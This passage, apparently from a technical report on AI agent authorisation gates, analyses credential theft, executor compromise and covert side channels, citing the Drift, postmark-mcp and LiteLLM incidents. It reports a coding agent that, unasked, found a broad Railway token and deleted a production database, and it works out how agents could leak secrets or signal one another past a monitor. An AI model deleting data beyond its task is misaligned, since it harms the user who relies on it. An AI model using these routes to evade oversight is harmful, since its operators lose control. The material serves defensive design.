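Credential compromise means that someone, or the agent itself, holds a credential that works without the gate. The credential may be a key to an outside service or the key the gate uses to sign capability tokens. A payment service, for example, checks the credential on a refund request, but it cannot check whether an AI agent proposed the refund or whether a gate approved it.

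| What happens | How a refund reaches the payment service | What AAI's records contain |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals the executor's key | Directly from the outsider | No entry |
| The agent finds a working key in its environment | Directly from the agent | No entry for the refund, though perhaps an earlier refusal |
| The gate's signing key leaks | Through the executor, with a false token | No quote and no deduction |

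### The $500 refund with a stolen key

AAI held back the agent's $500 refund because the refund needed 675 units of reserve and the budget was 500. Suppose an outsider copies the executor's key and requests the same refund from a laptop. The key is valid, so the payment service pays. For each proposal, Chen's audit stream records the reserve, the decision, the budget before and after, the executor's result, and hashes of the proposal and the action. The outsider made no proposal, so the stream has no entry for this refund and the budget does not change.

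Better contract rules cannot help, because AAI applies them only to proposals and makes no decision without one. Even if an operator cut the budget to zero and banned refunds, the thief's refund would still go through because it was never proposed. An auditor who replayed the record would reproduce it exactly and find no refund in it.

The theft also distorts later decisions. AAI's running total for that customer is still zero because it includes only money that the gate released. If the agent then proposes a genuine $300 refund on another of the customer's orders, AAI charges 1.5 × (300 − 50) = 375 units and issues a token. The account has then received $800, for which the contract would have required 1.5 × (800 − 50) = 1,125 units. A second refund on the same order might fail AAI's check of the order record, but the running total would still omit the stolen money.

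An operator who sees a full budget and no refusals may conclude that nothing has gone wrong. But a theft that bypasses the gate does not change what the gate's log contains, so any particular log L is equally likely either way:

Pr(L | theft) = Pr(L | no theft)

By Bayes' rule, reading the log should then not change the operator's estimate of the chance of theft. An operator who put the chance of a stolen key this month at 1 percent should still put it at 1 percent after a month of clean logs. PoE has the same weakness when a leaked credential makes its lemma on executor-only credentials false.

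### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Attackers used stolen credentials in this way against hundreds of companies in August 2025. Drift is a website chatbot owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Companies connected it to their Salesforce accounts, which store customer records, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets one application act on a user's account at another without the user's password.

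According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to the company's account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used the tokens from at least 8 to 18 August to export large volumes of data. The attackers did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, which answered their queries because the tokens were valid. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

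Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack (Cloudflare, 2025). The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days counting records, studying how the support team worked and looking up the limits on automated requests. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it, and reconstructed the attack from the remaining logs.

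Larsen and colleagues judge that the main aim was to collect more credentials. Cloudflare's customers had sometimes pasted secrets into support tickets, and the company found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no suspicious use.

Drift had no contract-level control, so the thefts are not evidence of how well one works. A gate inside Drift might have restricted the chatbot's queries to Salesforce, but the attackers sent their queries from their own machines, so those would not have passed through the gate.

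### When the agent finds the key

An agent can bypass the gate even with no attacker involved if its working environment contains a usable credential. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April, and Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote that it took nine seconds.

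*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, is the hosting provider Railway's own account of how an AI agent deleted a database it hosted. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. While working on something unrelated, the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step, found a long-lived Railway token on the user's machine and used it to send a delete command to Railway's API. Railway accepted the request as it would have accepted one from a deployment script, and later recovered the data.

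PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, according to a statement by Crane quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*. But the token gave access to everything in the account. Crane says Railway's process for creating tokens gave no warning of this. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens were available but acknowledges that the process did not make the choice obvious.

Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, during which the user could cancel them, but its API deleted immediately. The agent's token gave it access to the API, so the dashboard's delay had no effect. Abdelwahab does not describe a gate in front of the agent, but a contract-level control would not have helped either if the agent could read the token and call the API directly.

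If AAI had first refused the deletion, as it did in Chen's database tests, its log would contain only that refusal, and an investigator relying on the log would probably look elsewhere for the culprit.

### When the gate's signing key leaks

Someone with the gate's signing key can make payments without having a key to the payment service. They can sign a capability token for a $500 refund and give it to the executor, which then pays using its own payment key. Replacing only the payment key would not stop this, because the executor would use the new key to carry out the next forged token, and replacing only the signing key would leave a stolen payment key working.

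AAI's tokens contain details that could expose a forgery, such as the budget ledger's position at the time of the deduction. An executor that looked up that position for a forged token would find no deduction, or a deduction for a different action if the forger had copied the position from a real token. This check works only if the forger cannot also write to the ledger. An executor that checks only the signature, the expiry time and the current state of the order lacks this protection, because the forger can fill in all three correctly.

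In PoE, the gate's key also signs the certificate that declares a run valid. Rhodes and Kang give the recorder a separate key, so a forger still has to get the false approval into the recorder's log. If the recorder seals every correctly signed decision it receives, the log will contain an apparently valid authorisation for the theft, which is more misleading than an empty log. PoE keeps a registry of signing keys with their validity periods and current status so operators can retire a key, but this helps only after someone has noticed the leak.

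### The confused deputy

A harmful request can also come from the legitimate holder of a credential. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to any file in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was also in that directory. When a user who had no permission to write to the billing file named it as the output file, the compiler overwrote it.

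Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) explain why the obvious repairs do not work well. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users sometimes have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the billing file's name, but the directory may contain other sensitive files, and access control is not a compiler's job. Hardy argues that the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and nothing in the request showed which one applied. His remedy is a capability, which identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to it.

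An agent with access to a refund tool is a deputy of this kind. A complaint might persuade it to refund somebody else's order. Unlike in credential compromise, the request still passes through the gate, so AAI would turn a $500 refund into a draft for a human, whatever led the agent to propose it. A $40 refund would use no budget and could go out, unless the contract had a rule checking that the person who complained owns the order.

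Such a rule would follow from the architecture that Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, proposes on Cloudflare's blog. When a task starts, the system computes a ceiling on what the agent may do:

ceiling = approved task template ∩ authority of the person who started the task ∩ authority of the agent service

It then applies any further limits the data owner has set. Under this rule, an agent acting for one customer could not refund another customer's order, even though the refund service can refund both.

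The rule needs a single person whose authority counts. Silverlock describes an agent that serves a team in which Alice may see revenue data and Bob may not. If the agent has summarised a discussion that draws on Alice's data, it may reveal some of that data when Bob asks a question. Limiting the agent to what both may see would prevent this but make it less useful to Alice. According to Silverlock, a complete solution does not yet seem possible, and the suggested options are to separate the work for each person or accept the narrower limit.

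### Keeping secrets away from the agent

AAI already withholds its own credentials from the model. Silverlock extends this with a credential broker, which issues a separate credential for each task. The credential goes to the harness, and the model never receives the key needed to use it. Railway does something similar through its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may access, and the agent's machine stores no token.

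This defence assumes that the agent cannot find a working credential anywhere else. An operator can search configuration files and environment variables for secrets, but the 104 tokens in Cloudflare's support cases show how hard it is to find them all. A customer-service agent has to read support tickets, and a customer may paste a new token into one at any time.

Network restrictions provide a second barrier. In Silverlock's architecture, a control limits the agent's outgoing connections to approved destinations. An agent that found a Railway token could not use it if the control blocked direct connections to Railway's API. But an agent allowed to reach that API for another purpose might still be able to use the token, because the control often cannot read encrypted traffic.

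Brokering also concentrates risk, because a broker that holds credentials for many agents is a valuable target, as Drift was when it held the tokens of hundreds of companies. CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained why it kept those tokens in the cloud environment that the attackers entered. Moving secrets from the agent to a broker protects against accidents like the one at PocketOS, but not against a breach of the broker.

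### Short-lived and narrow tokens

If a credential leaks, its expiry time and permissions limit what the holder can do. The Internet Engineering Task Force's 2020 standard for OAuth token exchange defines a procedure for obtaining a more limited credential. A service presents a broad token and receives one restricted to a particular recipient, resource or set of permissions. The new token can also record who is acting for whom, including earlier delegations. As Silverlock notes, the standard leaves the new token's restrictions up to the issuing server's policy.

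Short lifetimes assume that an attacker needs more time than the token has left, and automated attacks often need very little. The Cloudflare export ran for 3 minutes and 22 seconds, or 202 seconds. Suppose an attacker steals a ten-minute token at a random moment and starts the same export at once. The chance that enough time remains is:

(600 − 202) / 600 ≈ 66 percent

A ten-minute limit would have interfered more with the five days of preparation, because the attacker would have needed new tokens repeatedly. But short-lived access tokens provide little protection if an attacker can also steal the refresh token, which lets its holder obtain new access tokens. Larsen and colleagues report that Salesloft revoked both access and refresh tokens.

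Narrow permissions work no matter how fast the attacker is. A token that could only change web domains could not have deleted PocketOS's database, even if the agent had been determined to delete it. But the outside service has to offer suitable limits. Railway's account, workspace and project tokens differ in how much of an account they reach. Abdelwahab does not say that they differ in which operations they allow, so a token for the production project alone might still have been able to delete its data. A payment service could enforce its own $50 limit on each refund request. This would block a $500 request that bypassed the gate, but a thief could send ten $50 requests unless the service also limited the running total.

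According to Silverlock, the MCP authorisation specification of July 2026 defines how a server checks OAuth tokens but not which tools or arguments a given agent may use. AAuth, a draft protocol from the same month, gives each running agent its own identity and includes tool permissions and audit, but it is unfinished. For now, an operator has to write most of the policy that limits what a token allows.

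### Tokens bound to one sender

An ordinary OAuth token works for anyone who has it. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), a 2023 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, ties a token to the legitimate client's private key. The client uses the key to sign a new proof for every request, and the service rejects any request without a valid proof, so an attacker who copies only the token cannot use it.

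This defence works only if the attacker cannot obtain or use the private key. If Drift had used bound tokens but stored the private keys beside them, the attackers might have taken both. They might also have used the keys without copying them, by sending requests from inside Drift's environment. Similarly, a coding agent that can read every file on a developer's machine could read a key stored there, so Silverlock keeps the key in the harness, where the model cannot reach it.

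DPoP is also limited because, as Silverlock points out, its proof covers the web address and the type of request but not the body, the query parameters or the arguments of a tool call. If the amount of a refund is in the body, the same proof is valid for $50 and for $500. He therefore requires the harness to freeze the complete request before authorising it, and to send exactly that version. AAI's fingerprint of the approved action has the same purpose. Neither measure helps against a confused deputy, whose requests carry a genuine proof because they come from the right sender.

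### Comparing outside records with the gate's log

Reconciliation means comparing an outside system's own records with the gate's log. Every refund that the payment service made with the executor's key should match exactly one refund in the log, and any unmatched refund needs an explanation. The thief's $500 refund would appear in the payment service's records but not in the log. The comparison would also expose a forged capability token, provided that the log entries come from the ledger and not from the tokens that the executor received.

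Comparing the records with the gate's decisions is much easier if only the executor uses its key. Otherwise, a refund that staff issue with the key looks the same as a theft. Each record also needs an identifier that links it to a gate decision, and each identifier should count only once, because a thief could copy one from an earlier refund.

Salesloft recommended a rougher version to companies whose software integrates with Drift. Drift's legitimate traffic came only from a published set of internet addresses, so these companies could check their connection logs against that set and treat successful logins from any other address as suspect. This would catch an attacker using a rented server but not one working inside Drift's own systems.

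Reconciliation relies on the outside system keeping a record that the thief cannot erase. In the Drift thefts, the attackers deleted their query jobs, but Larsen and colleagues found the underlying logs intact. Silverlock warns that encrypted traffic, activity outside the controlled paths and logging failures leave gaps, and recommends that operators state these gaps explicitly. Data theft is harder to reconcile than theft of money because a service may record every payment but not every read.

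Even a perfect comparison of records finds harm only after it has happened, so its value depends on whether anyone can still reverse it. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. A customer who compares records every 24 hours would now find an unauthorised deletion with at least 24 hours left to cancel it. A merchant may not be able to recover a $500 refund, because the recipient may already have withdrawn it. Cloudflare could replace the exposed tokens but could not retrieve the support cases.

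## Executor compromise and executor bypass

An agent can cause unapproved harm even when nobody has misused a credential. In an executor bypass, an effect reaches the outside world by a path the gate does not monitor. For example, the gate approves a coding agent's request to run a project's tests, and one of the test scripts deletes a folder of backups. The gate never received a proposal to delete anything. In an executor compromise, the gate approves an action, but the executor or a tool it calls does something else. An email tool might, for instance, secretly copy a stranger on an approved email to a customer.

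The two failures need different repairs. The deletion of the backups never went through the executor, so a more trustworthy executor would not have prevented it. The email with the hidden copy took the intended path, so closing off other paths would not have stopped the copy. Bypass violates Anderson's condition that the monitor must always be invoked. Compromise violates the condition that it must be tamper-proof, because AAI's executor makes the final check on each token and is therefore part of the protection mechanism. Anderson's remaining condition, that the mechanism be small enough to analyse, affects whether anyone finds either weakness in advance.

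### How an approved action and its effect come apart

One approved command can start other programs that the gate never checks, as in the backup example. This breaks the classical rule that a monitor must check every access, not only the first (restated in *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes*, Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

The gate may also run in the same process as the agent it restrains. Code in one process shares memory, so a plug-in loaded beside the gate can change its rules or call the executor directly. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating-system layer for agents and describes this weakness in several rival systems. AIOS, a research runtime, can run agents inside its own server process, where they can skip the interface meant to control them. In the SmythOS runtime, any code that reaches the underlying storage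 object can skip the permission check attached to it. Microsoft says that its governance toolkit works at the application level.

A gate and an executor can interpret a request differently even if neither is compromised. If the gate reads "4000" as cents and the payment tool reads it as dollars, the gate approves a $40 refund and the customer receives $4,000. AAI's earlier contract had a related fault because it treated a raw DROP TABLE command as an ordinary external commitment. If both components belong to the control, the mismatch is a bug. If an outside company runs the tool and changes its units, the mismatch is an excluded threat, provided the control's developer had stated the assumption that the units would not change.

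AAI's token checks catch only some of these failures.

| Mechanism | Condition that fails | Effect of AAI's token checks |
|---|---|---|
| An approved command starts further programs | Always invoked | Cover only the original command |
| The agent and the gate share a process | Tamper-proof | None, if the agent can alter the gate or use its signing key |
| The gate and the executor read a request differently | Always invoked, for the action that really runs | Pass, because the request itself has not changed |
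| A tool server adds an effect | Tamper-proof | Pass, because the addition comes later |
| The outside state changes between check and use | Always invoked, at the moment of use | Catch changes to the data behind the quote |

A token protects the interval between the gate's decision and when the executor redeems the token. It does not limit what a program does after the executor accepts it.

AAI only partly protects against changes in outside state. It fingerprints only the data on which the quote relied, so it can miss a relevant change elsewhere. A short interval may also remain between the executor's comparison and the write, during which the data could change. The outside system can close that interval by doing both in one indivisible step, for example by accepting an update only if the record still has the expected version number.

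### Flaws in one agent's source code

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in the code that connects a model to a computer. They studied OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's machine and can use its command line, files, browser and messaging applications. Every part of OpenClaw's connecting code, including the permission gate, runs with the agent's full privileges, so no internal barrier stops a fault in one part from affecting the others.

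The sample began with all 602 security advisories, or public notices of flaws, that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. Zhang and colleagues dropped 130 because they could not recover the code change that fixed the flaw, and 26 because the affected files contained no JavaScript or TypeScript to scan. Of the remaining 446, 12 had a severity rating of critical and 134 a rating of high. The flaws fell into 84 classes, including these:

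| Class of flaw | Advisories | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation bypass | 77 | A caller gets around a permission check |
| Path traversal | 31 | A file path leads outside the permitted folder |
| Command injection | 30 | Input becomes part of a command |
| Missing authorisation | 18 | The code does not check permission |
| Incomplete denylist | 16 | A list of forbidden items lacks an entry |
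| Check-to-use race | 10 | Something changes between the check and the action |
| Interpretation conflict | 5 | Two components read the same input differently |

The counts cover only flaws reported in one program, so they do not give a rate for agent runtimes in general. A project that attracts more scrutiny will publish more advisories. But the largest class, at 17 percent of the sample, is failures in the permission checks themselves. Zhang and colleagues also describe how the order of operations can defeat a sound check, such as when a program runs an add-on's setup code before the permission gate examines the add-on.

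They then tested whether automated scanners could find the flaws. Using only the 229 advisories published before 1 April, they wrote new rules for two scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, and tried them on the 217 published later. With standard rules, Semgrep detected 21.7 percent of the later flaws and CodeQL detected 13.8 percent. The new rules raised these rates to 66.8 and 75.1 percent. These figures are high estimates, because a flaw counted as detected if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the fix had changed.

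Searching a complete program was much harder. On a June 2026 version of OpenClaw with 16,433 source files, the two scanners with the new rules produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. A single reviewer examined 25 warnings from each scanner and found that only 6 of the 50, or 12 percent, matched the weakness the rule described. All six came from narrow rules and none from the rules that produced the most warnings, so the share of useful warnings in the full lists may be below 12 percent.

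Some flaws have almost no pattern that a scanner can recognise. For example, an incomplete list of forbidden items looks complete unless the reader knows what it should contain. Even with the new rules, neither scanner found more than half of these incomplete lists. Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small avoids much of this work, because people can read a small mechanism in full.

### A tool server that copied emails

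In September 2025 the security company Koi reported an executor compromise in postmark-mcp, a publicly available package that let AI assistants send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark says it had no part in the package. Someone had impersonated the company, built trust over 15 versions, and then added code to version 1.0.16 that secretly copied emails to an external server. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, also identifies it as the first malicious version.

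According to Koi, the malicious change was a single line. Koi estimated that the package leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads represented active organisations and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls this estimate a guess. Download counts can include repeated installations by the same user, and Koi sells protection against such packages.

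A gate in front of this server would have approved a message to one customer and issued a valid token. The server would then have added a second recipient and reported success. Stricter rules about recipients would not have helped, because the proposal listed only the customer. The developer later deleted the package from npm, the public repository that distributed it, but installed copies remained.

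Reconciliation could have revealed the theft, but only after the first copied email had gone out. Koi advised users to search their email logs for the hidden recipient. An operator could do this routinely by comparing the recipients in Postmark's records with those the gate approved.

### A gateway that collected keys

LiteLLM is an AI gateway, software that passes an application's requests to many AI providers, so it may hold keys for all of them. Like an executor, it sits between an application and outside services, though it does not enforce a contract. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were available for about 40 minutes. In both, the gateway's server file contained malicious code designed to search for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets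 and send them to an address resembling LiteLLM's own.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy, which LiteLLM used to scan its software for security problems. The scanner was part of the process for producing safe releases, and its compromise gave attackers a way into that process. An executor compromise also becomes a credential compromise, because someone who has collected the gateway's keys can use them from another machine even after the altered software is removed. LiteLLM therefore told affected users to replace every secret on their systems.

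Reviewing the public source code would not have exposed the malware. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out that the source code was clean and only the package on PyPI had been altered. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was not affected because its build used fixed versions of its dependencies. Fixing a version, or pinning, protects only users who start from a good one. If a user had first installed postmark-mcp at version 1.0.16 and pinned it, the software would have kept sending the hidden copies.

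### Moving the gate out of the agent's reach

Operating systems normally stop one process from changing another's memory, so running the gate in a separate process prevents a plug-in in the agent's process from rewriting the gate's rules while they are in use. But if both processes run under the same user account, the agent may still be able to edit the gate's configuration file or read its signing key from disk. Running the gate under a separate account or on a separate machine removes that access. None of these measures restrains the programs that an approved command starts on the agent's machine.

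AgentKernel restrains those programs through the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, much as ContractWarden does for marked files. Before a tool starts, a privileged guardian program works out which files, network addresses and domain lookups the tool may use. It loads this list into the kernel through eBPF, which runs small checking programs inside the kernel. Any program the tool starts inherits the list, and the guardian pauses any that violates it. A test script could not delete the backups unless the list allowed it to change the folder that holds them.

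Such a list could have blocked LiteLLM's malware, which needed to contact an address that no legitimate list would include. But AgentKernel applies its lists to tools that an agent calls, so an operator would have had to extend them to the gateway and the installation process. A list would not have stopped postmark-mcp from adding a hidden recipient, because the server could include it in the same request to Postmark as the approved one. The kernel could check where the request went, but not whether the hidden recipient belonged in it.

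Zou and colleagues assume that the kernel enforces the lists correctly and that agents have no other route to their tools. They acknowledge that eBPF has limited availability on macOS and Windows. They argue for the security properties from the design and leave machine-checked proofs to later work.

### Attestation and signatures

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the operating system cannot access. Through remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the program it has loaded. A gate could then refuse tokens to an executor with an unexpected fingerprint, which would stop an intruder who had replaced the executor on a server.

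Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program is malicious. If an operator had approved the malicious postmark-mcp 1.0.16, the hardware would have correctly confirmed that this version was running. AgentKernel can optionally keep agents' identity keys in enclaves. An intruder cannot copy a key out of a working enclave, but one who controls the surrounding software may still be able to use the enclave to sign data.

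Software publishers can similarly sign their releases. After the attack, LiteLLM began signing its container images, so someone with only a stolen publishing token could no longer pass off a fake image to users who check signatures. But the versions altered in March were PyPI packages, which image signatures do not cover. Signing also does not protect users if the attacker can change the software before the publisher signs it.

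### Checking the result

AgentKernel records every tool call and later compares the record with the agent's plan. The comparison reveals missing steps, extra steps and actions that the model reported but never performed. Zou and colleagues describe this as detection, not prevention. It also depends on tools reporting their actions accurately. The record of a call to postmark-mcp could show one email sent to one customer, as planned, even if the tool did more than that. Chen's AAI includes a fingerprint of the change in external state in its audit stream. This can expose an executor that misreports its actions only if something other than the executor measures the change and the auditor knows what the change should have been.

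An ordinary fault can also produce an extra effect. Suppose an executor requests a $40 refund and the connection fails before the reply arrives. If the refund went through and the executor tries again, the customer may receive $80 even though the gate approved only $40. Liu and colleagues make recovery depend on a receipt for the effect, and on how widely and for how long the system recognises duplicate requests. Their design also checks that the contract permits the assigned worker before work begins.

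Liu and colleagues' test implementation gave the expected answer for all 256 artificial combinations of conditions for assigning workers, and passed ten checks of recovery after a failed write. They claim these results only "under trusted inputs", so the tests support the decision rules but provide no evidence about a worker that lies about its identity or a service that issues a false receipt.

### When a lower layer is an improvement

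The trusted computing base is everything whose failure could break a security guarantee. Each defence removes some components from it but relies on others.

| Defence | What it can stop | What the operator relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Changes to the gate's memory | The operating-system kernel |
| Separate machine | Access to the gate's local files | That machine's administrators and network settings |
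| Kernel-enforced list | Access to unlisted files and addresses | The kernel and the program that writes the list |
| Attestation | A replaced executor | The hardware, its signing key and whoever approved the program |
| Signed release | A false release from someone without the key | The signing key and the build process |
| Comparison with outside records | An extra effect going unnoticed | The outside system's records |

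Moving a check into the kernel is usually an improvement, because the operator depended on the kernel already. A gate inside the agent's process can fail if someone subverts either that process or the kernel beneath it. With a guardian and kernel-enforced rules, the relevant failures are those of the kernel and the guardian. By the union bound, the chance of failure is at most:

- with the gate in the agent's process: ε_process + ε_kernel
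- with enforcement in the kernel: ε_guardian + ε_kernel

The kernel's term is the same in both designs, so the bound falls if the guardian is harder to subvert than the agent's process. It should be, because the agent's process handles web pages and third-party plug-ins, and the guardian can avoid both. The comparison covers only the harm that both designs can check. For example, a kernel cannot replace the gate's rule about refund amounts if it cannot distinguish a $40 refund from a $4,000 one.

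Signing keys can add a new dependency. In AgentKernel, every agent's identity depends on a remote registry, and Zou and colleagues call the theft of the registry's signing key catastrophic for that part of the system. One key is easier to guard than many scattered secrets, but its loss affects every agent that relies on it. The tradeoff makes sense if the operator keeps the key in dedicated hardware, away from the systems it protects. If the key is on the same build server as the publishing token, one break-in can expose both, so signing adds little protection.

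AgentKernel's trusted computing base includes the registry, a local security service, the connections to models, tools and storage, the kernel's eBPF system and the cryptography, and Zou and colleagues do not claim that it is small. For a simple tool, an operator may do better by removing a component than by adding a layer beneath it. For example, an executor that sends its own requests to Postmark needs no third-party tool server, and the operator can read the short piece of code that fills in the recipients.

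## Hidden side channels

An operator can keep every credential out of the agent's reach, write a short and trustworthy executor, and still lose data through calls that the gate correctly approved. Suppose a customer-service agent may open any of eight help pages on an outside website. It opens page 3 if the customer is under investigation for fraud and page 5 otherwise. Neither request contains anything about the customer, but someone who runs the website and knows the pattern can tell whether the customer is under investigation.

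A side channel leaks information through something not meant to carry it, such as the choice of page. A covert channel is a side channel that a sender uses on purpose. In an open transfer, by contrast, the secret appears in a field that the gate reads, as when an agent writes "under investigation for fraud" in an email. A rule about message contents or the data's origin could catch it.

### The confinement problem

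Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. If the program does its job badly, the wrong output is evidence for a complaint, but it may also pass the data to the program's owner, generally without leaving a sign. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except its caller.

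Lampson sorted the possible leaks into storage, legitimate channels and covert channels. The program might write to a file that its owner reads later. It might also encode data in a legitimate channel such as its bill, which the owner has to see. A strict format for bills would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. An agent can leak data the same way through refunds. If the contract's cap allows any amount from $40.00 to $40.99, the cents alone can carry log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. Lampson's covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all". For example, a program can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use while another program reads the pattern from the machine's speed.

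A protection mechanism can also become a channel. Many operating systems stop one program from reading a file while another is writing to it. A program can therefore signal by opening or closing a file, whatever the file contains, and its partner can read the signal by checking whether it can open the same file.

Complete isolation would stop all of this, but Lampson considered it impractical. He proposed masking instead, in which the caller determines everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The customer would calculate the bill from a published price list, and the operating system would make the program's use of the machine match a specification, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses. Because this may take a lot of resources, he also suggested limiting how much the covert channels can carry, which would take fewer resources, for customers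 who can accept some leakage.

### Where an agent can leak

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured six channels in agents that browse the web. They showed an agent a page with four references, one of which matched its current task, and tried to identify the match from the requests that reached their server.

| Channel | What the website's owner observes | Most bits per signal | Correct readings |
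|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Whether a request arrives | 1 | 89.6% |
| Choice | Which of k pages the agent opens | log₂ k | 93.8% |
| Count | How many requests arrive, up to k | log₂ k | 73.5% |
| Order | The order in which the agent opens m pages | log₂ (m!) | 67.9% |
| Timing | Which of b time ranges the delay falls in | log₂ b | 58.6% |
| Size | Which of b size ranges the transfer falls in | log₂ b | 62.4% |

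Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The percentages exclude trials that produced no signal, which were more than half of the trials for size. Choice gave the most accurate readings because it directly reflects what the agent needs, while network delays blur timing.

A gate adds another channel through its own approvals and refusals. In AAI, the verdict depends on the remaining budget, which two agents may share. Suppose agent A knows a secret that agent B does not, and both can refund the same customer from a shared budget of 500 units. A signals "yes" by refunding $200, which uses 225 units, and "no" by doing nothing. B then proposes a $300 refund. If A did nothing, B's refund needs 1.5 × (300 − 50) = 375 units and goes through. If A refunded $200, B's refund needs 450 units but only 275 remain, so the gate holds it back. B learns one bit from the verdict, much as Lampson's second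 program learns one from whether a file is locked.

This channel is slow and costly, because AAI never returns used budget. Giving each agent its own budget would close the channel, but the two agents could then commit twice as much money to one customer.

### How many calls a secret needs

An agent that can choose freely among k acceptable actions can send up to log₂ k bits with each call. With eight help pages, that is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Twenty calls carry 60 bits, enough for a 16-digit card number (about 53 bits). A 128-bit cryptographic key needs 43 calls (128 / 3 ≈ 42.7). Each call is permitted, and none contains any part of the key. In AAI, the calls would count only against the read budget.

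Noise reduces the rate. If the observer misreads a fraction e of the calls, and each wrong reading is equally likely, the capacity per call is:

C = log₂ k − H(e) − e log₂ (k − 1), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

With eight pages and one misreading in ten, C = 3 − 0.47 − 0.28 = 2.25 bits, so sending the key takes at least 57 calls. Lampson recognised that noise alone does not close a channel. If a program has any effect on the system, however small, a suitable code can get the information through reliably.

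| Change | Bits per call | Calls needed for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 43 |
| The observer misreads one call in ten | 2.25 | 57 |
| The contract allows only two of the pages | 1 | 128 |
| The gate replaces half of the choices at random | 0.78 | 164 |
| The contract fixes the pages and their order | 0 | Impossible through the choice of page |

A rate limit slows the leak but does not reduce the number of bits sent per call. At ten calls a day, the key takes five days to leak. If the operator also replaces the key every day, the observer gets only 30 of its 128 bits and still has 2⁹⁸ possibilities to try. Daily replacement does not work for a card number or a medical diagnosis, which the operator cannot change.

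*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a system from the company Enclawed that applies such limits to an agent's outgoing messages. The system gives each destination an allowance of suspicious bits, which refills at a fixed rate, and delays or cancels suspicious messages once the allowance is used up. It also imposes fixed formats. For example, five labelled fields can appear in 120 orders, which could carry 6.9 bits, so the system always puts them in the same order. To counter leaks through message timing, it can add random delays, which only slow the leak, or release messages at a fixed pace, which removes the signal in the intervals between them.

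Metere tested the monitor against 15 methods of hiding data in text, images, audio and timing. The monitor eliminated the leak in every case except the average brightness of images, where it held the leak to a stated limit. An attacker could still invent another method, and the tests did not cover data hidden in the choice between permitted tool calls. Metere does not claim to eliminate all leakage, because an agent can always convey one bit by sending or withholding a message.

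### Why watching one run is not enough

A gate misses these leaks for a reason that better rules cannot fully remove. Compare two runs of the customer-service agent that differ only in the secret:

| | Customer under investigation | Customer not under investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Read the customer's file | Read the customer's file |
| Step 2 | Open help page 3 | Open help page 5 |
| Step 3 | Send the standard reply | Send the standard reply |

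The contract permits every step in both runs. Information leaks through the difference between them, but the gate checks only one. The leak gets through if the gate allows both runs, but refusing the first would also stop an agent that opens page 3 for every customer and therefore leaks nothing.

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) proved more generally that mechanisms that watch a system's steps and stop it when it is about to break a policy, such as reference monitors and firewalls, can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some identifiable bad thing never happens, so any violation shows up at a definite point within a single run. "No refund above $50 without approval" is a safety property, but a limit on what outsiders can infer is not, because it depends on what the system would have done if the secret had been different.

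The property the operator wants is non-interference. Let O(r) be everything an outsider can observe of run r. Then:

O(r) = O(r′) for all runs r and r′ that differ only in the secret

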